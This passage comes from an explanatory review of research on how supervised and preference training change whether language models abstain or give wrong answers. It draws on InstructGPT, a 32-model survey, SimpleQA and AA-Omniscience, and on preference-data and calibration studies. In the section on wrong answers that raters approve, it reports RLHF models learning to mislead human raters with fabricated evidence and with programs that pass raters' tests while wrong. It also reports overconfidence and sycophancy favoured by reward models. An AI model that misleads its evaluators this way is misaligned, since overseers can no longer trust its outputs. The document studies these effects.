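Someone who wants an RLCR model to abstain still has to choose a confidence below which to withhold its answers, and how well that works depends on how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random from the unfamiliar sets, the RLCR model gives the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model with ordinary verified-answer training. Any cut-off for the RLCR model would still let through many wrong answers and hold back many right ones.

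## Released model families and current assistants

The experiments so far mostly used public training recipes. The most widely used assistants are far less documented, and the evidence about them comes mainly from comparing finished models. InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models, is an early exception because OpenAI reported results for its supervised and preference-trained versions side by side.

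### InstructGPT after SFT and after PPO

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to GPT-3, using about 13,000 prompts with example responses. A team of about 40 contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a second set of 33,000. The researchers used these rankings to train the reward model for PPO.

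The contractors preferred InstructGPT's response to that of the largest SFT model 73% of the time. This figure is weak evidence about hard prompts, because the contractors had instructions to skip prompts where the task was very unclear and, generally, any that needed expertise they lacked.

Ouyang and colleagues did not record blanks or refusals. Their contractors marked each response for faults such as failing to follow the instruction, making things up or giving harmful advice, but the form had no entry for a non-answer. The only hint of blanks comes from a test in which models continued sentences, many of them toxic. The SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but they also fit the prompt worst, and raters liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest the model may have produced "very short or degenerate responses".

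The evidence on unfamiliar instructions is also thin. Over 96% of the training data was in English, and very little of it was about code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. When asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not count how often it occurred. They also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, not with the SFT model, so the examples can't show whether SFT or PPO taught InstructGPT to handle such requests.

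PPO led to more invention than SFT on tasks where the prompt supplies all the material, such as summarising a text. Ouyang and colleagues emphasise that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses on these tasks, about half GPT-3's rate of 41%. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also includes the SFT model, with rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The two InstructGPT figures differ, but both are more than double the SFT model's. Some of the gap may come from length, since a longer response has more room for an invented detail.

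### True answers and empty ones

The results on TruthfulQA show the opposite pattern. This benchmark has 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Specially trained models judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the share of true answers minus the share that are both true and informative is roughly the rate of non-answers.

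Ouyang and colleagues used three prompts. One contained six example questions with answers, another instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and the third combined the two. The table gives results for the largest models. Each cell lists the shares of answers that were true and informative, true but uninformative, and false, in that order. The last column is for the version of PPO that the paper calls InstructGPT, which mixes in more training on pretraining text.

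| Prompt | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.1%, 24.4%, 48.5% | 75.2%, 0.3%, 24.5% | 68.9%, 2.3%, 28.8% |
| Instruction only | 25.7%, 40.8%, 33.5% | 38.2%, 49.7%, 12.1% | 49.4%, 32.1%, 18.5% |
| Both | 20.6%, 64.6%, 14.8% | 58.8%, 35.6%, 5.6% | 31.5%, 29.5%, 39.0% |

When prompted with examples only, the SFT model gave an uninformative reply to about a quarter of the questions and the PPO model to almost none. False answers also fell by half. If PPO had only made the model attempt more questions, false answers would have increased, so it must also have changed the content of the answers. At least part of the difference is therefore due to greater competence.

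With only the instruction to abstain, the order reversed, and the PPO model gave more uninformative replies than the SFT model (49.7% compared with 40.8%). With both the instruction and the examples, the SFT model again gave more.

When the prompt has both parts, the version with pretraining text looks much more like a case of willingness to answer than plain PPO does, although both learned from the same preferences. Its share of uninformative replies was 35 points lower than that of SFT. About 11 of those points went to true and informative answers and 24 to false ones.

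Two details of the procedure make the SFT column less certain. The researchers cut every answer off at its first line break, so an answer that began with one would have been left blank. PPO training also started from a different model than the SFT model in the table. The SFT model in the table was trained on the example responses 16 times, while the model PPO started from was trained on them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Some of the SFT model's odd behaviour could come from repeating a small dataset so many times.

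### Avoidance in 32 models

The survey by Zhou and colleagues, introduced earlier for its three-way sorting of responses, is the broadest evidence that non-answers have given way to errors. It covers ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience research project. All 32 received five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits;
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters;
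- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city;
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic facts to graduate level;
- transforming supplied information, for example by listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

The researchers gave the models every item in 15 phrasings, drawn from or inspired by sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. They used no system prompt (hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's message) and turned off random sampling. They then sorted the roughly 4.2 million responses with pattern-matching rules. As the earlier example of a fixed refusal showed, removing randomness can make a non-answer look more or less common than it is under ordinary sampling.

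Their main measure of overreach is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong rather than avoidant:

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and avoids the other 30. Its ratio is 30/60, or 50%. If its successor gets 80 right and 15 wrong and avoids 5, the ratio rises to 75% even though the number of errors has halved. The ratio covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it has to be read together with the error rate across all questions.

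In this survey, models tuned to follow instructions avoided questions much less often than untuned models. They gave more correct answers but also many more wrong ones, which replaced much of the avoidance. The change was drastic in the GPT family, where avoidance almost disappeared by GPT-4, and milder but still clear in LLaMA.

### What the untuned models were avoiding

Much of the untuned models' avoidance was irrelevant text, like GPT-3's extra story prompts above. Replacing it with a plausible wrong sum is bad for users, who may believe it. But the irrelevant text wasn't a sign of caution, so losing it didn't make the models less cautious. The tuned models' remaining avoidance shifted towards "I don't know" responses. Zhou and colleagues count this as a good sign, though the shift was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

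The untuned models were also very sensitive to how a question was phrased. GPT-3 davinci and the untuned LLaMA models could do some easy items, but only when the phrasing was carefully chosen. Tuned models were generally more stable. Avoidance on easy items therefore fell partly because tuned models could respond to ordinary wordings of tasks that their untuned versions could already do.

BLOOM includes six pairs of models with the same pretraining, one untuned and one tuned, and LLaMA includes three. These pairs let Zhou and colleagues compare the effect of tuning with that of size. The tuned models had lower avoidance and more errors than the untuned ones. In the untuned models, errors also rose considerably with size, possibly because larger models more often write something that counts as an answer. Part of the shift from avoidance to error can therefore happen without tuning.

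The BLOOM pairs are the best evidence against attributing the behavior to preference training alone. The tuned BLOOMz models had only supervised training, yet Zhou and colleagues report that their observations about GPT and LLaMA also apply to BLOOM. According to the earlier account of copied responses, SFT on examples that nearly always contain an answer should produce this behavior. The tuned LLaMA models did have preference training, but the study compares them with untuned models, not with versions saved after SFT, so the LLaMA results could come from either stage.

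### Avoiding the hard questions

A model with good discrimination would avoid more questions as they became harder, because it would be less likely to answer them correctly. Correctness fell with difficulty for nearly all the models, so difficulty was a reasonable guide to when they should decline. But avoidance was at most weakly related to difficulty. Sometimes it rose at first and then levelled off, and it seldom rose faster than errors did. Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty in which the models succeeded or declined so consistently that a user could expect errors to be rare.

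The few exceptions are the last three GPT models, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4, whose avoidance rose somewhat with difficulty on anagrams, cities and science. These models had the most preference and safety training. They may have become slightly better at telling hard questions from easy ones even as they answered more, but the correlations are weak, and GPT-4 avoided so few questions that its avoidance could hardly follow difficulty closely.

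The science questions have four options, so a model that guesses blindly instead of leaving answers blank gets about 25% of those guesses right. Some of the tuned models' extra correct answers on this task may therefore be lucky guesses that a more cautious model would have withheld.

### The closest match in the GPT family

Three GPT models, each with 175 billion parameters, come close to a comparison of supervised and preference training. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a supervised method called FeedME, and text-davinci-003 with PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the same difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

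Avoidance fell drastically between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, and errors increasingly took its place. This is what we would expect if preference training makes models more willing to answer. But text-davinci-003 has 500 times as many parameters as GPT-3 ada, and OpenAI added both supervised tuning and PPO between the two models, so this comparison isn't enough to tell how much of the change PPO caused.

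Even comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. OpenAI used the best data it had at the time for each model, so their data may differ too. The supervised method, FeedME, also made some use of human judgements. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it trains on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. Few blanks or needless refusals would get full marks, so this selection probably removed most of them from the supervised data. If so, text-davinci-002 would already decline much less often than a model trained on unfiltered examples might.

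The next release, GPT-3.5-turbo, instead avoided slightly more questions than text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 then avoided fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo was also trained from human feedback, by an undisclosed method, and had safety fine-tuning and a moderation filter on its output. More training of this general kind therefore doesn't always reduce avoidance. The added safety measures are a likely cause of the increase, but the study wasn't designed to isolate their effect.

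These models are now several generations old. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar behaviour in o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, including answers to tasks beyond the models' abilities. The examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the problem still occurred in these systems, but not how often.

### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

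More recent evidence comes from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions scored so that abstentions are counted separately from errors. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that, without web browsing, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than the ordinary assistants GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that extra reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know an answer. By contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues found a drop in abstention in two other reasoning models, though they used unanswerable questions, while SimpleQA's have answers.

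Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee abstention on SimpleQA either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two small reasoning models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. The last two rows of the table follow from those results.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Share of attempts that were right | 24% | 46% |
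| Share of non-correct responses that were wrong | 99% | 33% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its rate of right answers was only 2 points lower, so it avoided about 25 errors for every correct answer it lost. Counting only right answers would still put o4-mini slightly ahead. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues that rewarded abstaining, the best ratio was 7.5 errors avoided for every correct answer lost.

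A higher threshold for answering can't explain this without some ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it attempted only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of all the questions right. If the two models have the same knowledge, and GPT-5-thinking-mini's right answers are all to questions that o4-mini also gets right, then GPT-5-thinking-mini answers 92% of the questions o4-mini gets right and only 34% of the rest, which is good discrimination.

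The assumption may well be false, because the models are separate products and their knowledge probably differs. GPT-5-thinking-mini might be able to answer more questions correctly than o4-mini, but decline many that it would have got right. Testing this would require making it answer every question. The comparison shows that a newer assistant can decline far more often than its predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drift towards answering everything, but it can't identify which part of the training was responsible.

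### Abstention across developers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models from many developers. The benchmark has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers in 42 subjects, including law, health and software. The models had no search or other tools. The prompt told them to say so clearly if they didn't know the answer, because that was better than getting it wrong. A grading model marked each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

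The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Abstentions and partial answers count as zero. Wei and colleagues used the same values as rewards in training, so the best confidence threshold for answering is again 1/2. But the prompt doesn't give the size of the penalty, so a model that declined at 40% confidence and one that declined at 70% could both be following the instruction.

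Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the number of incorrect answers divided by all answers that aren't fully correct. Zhou and colleagues used the same ratio, except for the treatment of partial answers. The table gives approximate results for four models, with the missing shares worked out from the published accuracy, index and hallucination rates. "High" is GPT-5's setting for long reasoning.

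| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |

These assistants differed widely in how often they tried to answer. The lowest attempt rate among the 36 models was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. The 42% is almost certainly Claude 4.5 Haiku's, because if it had attempted 65% or more of the questions, over a quarter of its answers would have to be partly right. GPT-5 can't have abstained on more than about 12% of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5, by 3 percentage points, but also fewer incorrectly, by about 18 points.

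Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Scores were low partly because the researchers chose questions that leading models found hard. The same models might give many more right answers than wrong ones on the questions users normally ask.

A model can improve both its hallucination rate and its index without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right has a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of −20. If it then declines half the questions at random, it gets 20 right and 30 wrong, so its hallucination rate falls to 37.5% and its index rises to −10. Any model that is right less than half the time can improve both scores this way. Claude 4.5 Haiku's low hallucination rate could therefore reflect a high threshold for answering, good self-knowledge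 or some of each. Only about 42% of its right or wrong answers were right, compared with 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but it also knew many fewer of the facts.

General ability predicted these results poorly. Larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a higher index than newer and generally more capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on tests of general ability but gave many wrong answers here. Jackson and colleagues infer that reliability depends on factors besides size and suggest that better architecture or training might improve it. The results are consistent with developers setting different thresholds for answering, deliberately or not.

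The figures date from November 2025. Developers have released newer models since then, so the figures don't measure the assistants in use in late 2026. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions, which may slightly favour or disadvantage OpenAI's models.

### What lies between the training and the response

Developers rarely publish enough about training to explain why one assistant declines half the questions and another declines almost none. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had to list the feedback method for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as unknown. The difference might come from supervised examples of admitting ignorance, raters who reward candour, a reinforcement learning penalty for wrong answers, or different knowledge from pretraining. An outsider who sees only the final responses can't tell these causes apart.

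As in the tests with images, the instructions around a question can matter as much as the training. Zhou and colleagues gave the models no system prompt, while Jackson and colleagues told them that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, so the attempt rates in the two studies are not comparable, even as a rough trend over time. In the InstructGPT results, adding an instruction changed which of two models declined more often. Consumer assistants usually have long system prompts, which their developers can revise without retraining the model, so a user may notice a change in refusals that has nothing to do with preferences or rewards.

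If the choir secretary asks who taught an obscure composer, an assistant with web access should look the name up instead of declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit assistants with web access, because a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can search when it needs to. That is plausible, but their test doesn't measure it. Whether a model declines or guesses without tools may not predict whether it searches when it can, since a model that guesses might still search by default.

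GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 both had a moderation filter on their output, so some of what a tester records as avoidance may come from the filter rather than the model. Blanks are particularly hard to interpret. The grading prompt in AA-Omniscience treats an empty response as not attempted, which scores the same as an honest "I don't know". If a filter deletes an answer, or a reasoning model runs out of tokens before reaching one, the model receives no penalty and scores higher than if it had answered incorrectly.

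## What human raters and reward models prefer

Researchers can examine the training signal directly because many reward models and some of the preference data behind current assistants are public. Under the threshold formula, how readily a preference-trained model answers should depend on how its raters score a non-answer relative to a wrong answer, and on how often they mistake wrong answers for right ones. Researchers have measured something close to each, but seldom on the same prompts. A trained model also doesn't always learn the preferences in its data.

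### Refusals in preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which traits to look for. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then broke the difference between two paired responses into a few recurring features, and a language model described each feature in words. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a response's win rate when length is held constant.

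The table lists the features most closely related to answering or declining. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM covers values and contentious topics, and Arena comes from a public site where users enter their own prompts and compare two models' answers. The Reddit data use votes on replies.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
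|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | claims it can generate images, instead of stating that it can't | −3 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects, instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | gives advice directly, instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request, instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
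| PRISM | won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion, instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

The dislike of refusals on Arena is the largest effect here. If that effect is symmetrical, the answer beats the refusal in about 65% of such pairs. In the earlier example, where the supervised model answers 40% of the time and β is 0.5, that preference would raise that rate to about 71%.

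But these are mostly policy refusals. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the feature was strongest, they found one response correctly refusing a toxic request and the other often complying with it. They had also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. The −31 is therefore very little evidence of how users would judge "I don't know" against a wrong fact. The image feature is a bit closer to that comparison. Claiming to be able to produce an image did no better than admitting inability, presumably because users notice when no picture appears.

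HH-RLHF is more relevant to hard prompts. Its raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, so they might well prefer a model that guessed a dose for the dog to one that asked what the dog weighs. However, the feature for uncertainty also includes deflection, and raters may have disliked the evasiveness more than the doubt.

Unlike some other analyses, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes that refusal is not a strong distinguishing factor in the human preferences it examined. Raters may not care whether a model refuses, or they may reward refusals of harmful requests and penalise other refusals, so that the two effects roughly cancel out on average.

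### When the data favour declining

The HH-RLHF raters disliked compliance with violent or illegal requests as much as they disliked deflection, by 14 points in each case. Training on such data should make a model decline harmful prompts more often and prompts it is unsure about less often, and a single refusal rate would mix the two changes.

The first of these effects does appear in trained models. In the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, an SFT model answered most harmful requests but refused nearly all of them after DPO on data that included safety examples.

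The evidence that Arena voters' dislike of refusals carries over to models comes mostly from a reward model rather than a chat model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where it has to pick the best of several responses. It got 8.9% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, it got 46.2% right, and its other scores hardly changed. The reward model had clearly learned to penalize refusals from those pairs. Movva and colleagues didn't tune a chat model on either version of the votes, but they cite earlier work by Ivison and colleagues in which training on Arena data made models less safe.

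People outside the rating process also tend to react badly to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of different ways to decline, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of conversations with 15 models to study what users did after a refusal. Because sampling is random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, which makes the logs a natural experiment. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no clear effect, except for one positive estimate, which arose because persistent users retried the refused request. A developer who used continued conversation as a reward would therefore penalise some models' refusals, including correct ones.

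### Hedges and stated confidence

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also picked plain text 9% more often than text with phrases such as "I'm 100% certain", so they weren't rewarding confidence as such.

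These effects are small, but the reward model trained on the data showed a much larger one. For questions about a country's capital, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these are read as Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted win rate above 99% for the plain ones. But the test responses were only openings such as "I think it's", with no capital named. Few preference pairs contain such fragments, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

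The same team compared three GPT-3 models. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty, while the pretrained model and the supervised text-davinci-002 used more expressions of uncertainty. This is consistent with the model learning the bias from raters, although these releases may differ in their data as well as their training method.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 participants difficult questions about capitals and only the opening words of an AI's reply to each. Participants chose to rely on the answer almost 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and about as often when it was plain, with no sign of confidence or doubt. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that stops hedging can therefore mislead people without claiming to be certain.

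Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence alone affects reward models' preferences. They added a confidence score out of 10 to responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Some comparisons used two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the response had been the worse one in its original pair.

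To test whether this bias passes into a trained model, the researchers ran PPO on an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. They tested it on six question sets with two styles of prompt, for 12 comparisons. After ordinary PPO, calibration error was lower than after SFT in 9 of the 12, although the paper's summary says PPO made calibration worse. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could act on the score directly. Calibration error was then higher than after SFT in 9 of the 12.

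A third run used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, which had learned to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 0.21 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.22 |
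| PPO with confidence prompts and corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, and accuracy is almost the same in both. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias toward confidence can make the trained model overconfident, at least when the model has to give confidence scores during training.

Calibration improved after ordinary PPO because the model solved more problems, not necessarily because it had become better at judging its own answers. On the GSM8K maths problems, with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. In both cases the error is almost equal to the share of wrong answers, as it would be if the model claimed nearly full confidence every time.

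### Longer responses

A blank or a one-line refusal is short, so a preference for length would count against it on any prompt. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that human raters in HH-RLHF tended to favour longer responses. Language models acting as judges favoured length more strongly, often choosing the longer response even where the human rater had chosen the shorter one. But in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

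Length can also become a target in training, which Singhal and colleagues studied in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). According to a later summary by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, a model trained on a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes produced long responses of lower quality. None of these results are about non-answers, so it is only an inference that a preference for length removes them. Length also can't fully explain the low win rate of refusals on Arena, because Movva and colleagues controlled for it.

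### Wrong answers that raters approve

The other quantity in the threshold formula is how many errors raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured it before and after training, on two tasks that people find hard to check quickly.

In the reading task, the model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. The 35 raters were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgements.

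PPO trained the supervised models further on rewards meant to resemble human judgement. For reading, one reward model learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments and another from Arena votes. For programming, the team had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

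PPO raised the raters' approval in all three cases but barely improved the models' accuracy. In the table, the share of wrong answers approved covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO. The last column comes from the earlier formula, with rewards of 1 for an approved answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for a refusal, on the assumption that raters recognise every correct answer.

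| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved: before, after | Implied answering threshold: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 15%, 0% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 6%, 0% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 29%, 4% |

Even before PPO, these raters missed enough errors that guessing would earn more reward than declining, even when the model was fairly unlikely to be right. After PPO, they approved most of the wrong answers in the reading task, so a model rewarded according to their verdicts would do best never to decline. A second round of preferences from the same people would favour answering even more strongly than the first.

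Raters tried at least as hard after PPO. They used the full three minutes on both reading models and spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO (558 seconds compared with 540). But the errors looked different. The supervised reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, while the PPO model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing fabricated evidence. Wrong programs from the supervised model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After PPO, wrong programs could pass every test the rater wrote, and they were also harder to read.

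As a control, the team trained models on a reward for actual correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem therefore comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning alone.

Neither task allowed the model to abstain, so the experiment doesn't show that a model stops abstaining. The implied thresholds are predictions about what training would do if the responses included refusals. The programming result also comes from a stand-in for human judgement, though the stand-in agreed with individual raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

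### Why difficulty makes this worse

Anyone can recognise a refusal at a glance, however hard the question is, but recognising a wrong answer takes knowledge or time, and harder questions demand more of both. A rater who reads the choir secretary's table sees at once if the model has declined to name a teacher in row four. Checking whether it invented the name might take an afternoon with a music dictionary. As questions get harder, the penalty for refusing therefore stays about the same, while the average penalty for a wrong answer shrinks because raters catch fewer errors.

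Models also make more mistakes on hard prompts. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and raters miss a tenth of its errors. Then 1% of its answers are wrong but approved. If it is right on 30% of hard questions and raters miss half of its errors, 35% of its answers are wrong but approved, and these make up more than half of all approved answers to hard questions.

Some developers don't have raters judge prompts that require expertise they lack. OpenAI, for example, told the InstructGPT contractors to skip such tasks. The reward model then has to score hard prompts by extrapolating from easier ones. If raters nearly always preferred an attempt to a refusal on the easier prompts, the reward model may score attempts higher on the hard ones too.

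### What raters compare, and by what rule

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a written rule to rank refusals against wrong answers to questions about supplied legal texts. If the text doesn't contain the answer, abstaining ranks above any attempt. If it does, any attempt, even a wrong one, ranks above abstaining. Faithfulness, correctness and completeness count only when comparing two attempts or two abstentions.

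The researchers applied the rule to 100 questions, each with six variants of the retrieved text. This gave 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 produced a clear preference. A reward model that learned the rule perfectly would train a model to detect missing information in the text, but it would also penalise the model for being cautious about a passage it had failed to understand. In the formula, the chance that the text is sufficient would replace the model's chance of being right. The researchers chose the rule themselves, so it isn't evidence of what lawyers or other readers would prefer.

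Instructions to raters have less influence if the paired responses don't differ in the relevant way. Raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, sampled with a lot of randomness, and often differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and Movva and colleagues found that those differed mainly in content. A reward model can therefore learn much less about refusing from Community Alignment.

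Measured preferences also depend on whether raters score responses separately or rank them in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the two methods on the same responses and found that about 60% of the feedback could yield contradictory preferences. Human raters treated two responses as equal 41% of the time when they scored them and 31% of the time when they ranked them. A mild dislike of refusals could therefore show up as a tie in the scores but as a preference in the rankings.

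Replacing human raters with a language model changes the preferences again. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human and model judges on responses that fulfil a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured these responses about four percentage points less than people did, while the other model judges were closer to the human raters. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges preferred the sycophantic version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who switched from human raters to a model judge might get a model that refuses more sensitive requests but agrees more readily with a false premise.

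## Confidence scores and internal signs of not knowing

Leng and colleagues showed that a reward model's bias toward confidence can pass into the language model trained with it. That language model may sound more confident and answer more often without losing any information about the gaps in its knowledge. Its confidence scores and internal activity can therefore indicate uncertainty even when it answers confidently.

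### Why answering more isn't better calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

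Suppose a model produces a best guess and a confidence for each of 100 questions, and an evaluator uses two bins:

| Bin | Questions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90% | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| Low | 40 | 50% | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. If the model answers only the questions in the high bin, it gets 45 right and 15 wrong. If training lowers its threshold so that it answers everything, it gets 67 right and 33 wrong. Its confidence in each guess and its ECE over all 100 questions stay the same. But an evaluator who counted only the answers the model gave would see ECE fall from 0.15 to 0.11 and might conclude that calibration had improved.

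AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination separately. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In this example, it is 0.61, and it would still be 0.61 if the model reported 75% and 55% instead of 90% and 50%, although its ECE would then be zero.

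### Calibration before and after tuning

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 with first observing that pretrained models are typically well calibrated and become poorly calibrated after training on human preferences. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished assistant can't show how much of the change came from supervised fine-tuning.

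Two other early papers examined whether a model could assess its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models predict the probability that their proposed answers were true. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports that the models could do this, and that their calibration improved significantly with more examples in the prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) studied ways of prompting models tuned on human feedback to state their confidence. Xie and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that such tuning makes models systematically overconfident. The two results are compatible, because a model can overrate all its answers and still rate the right ones higher than the wrong ones.

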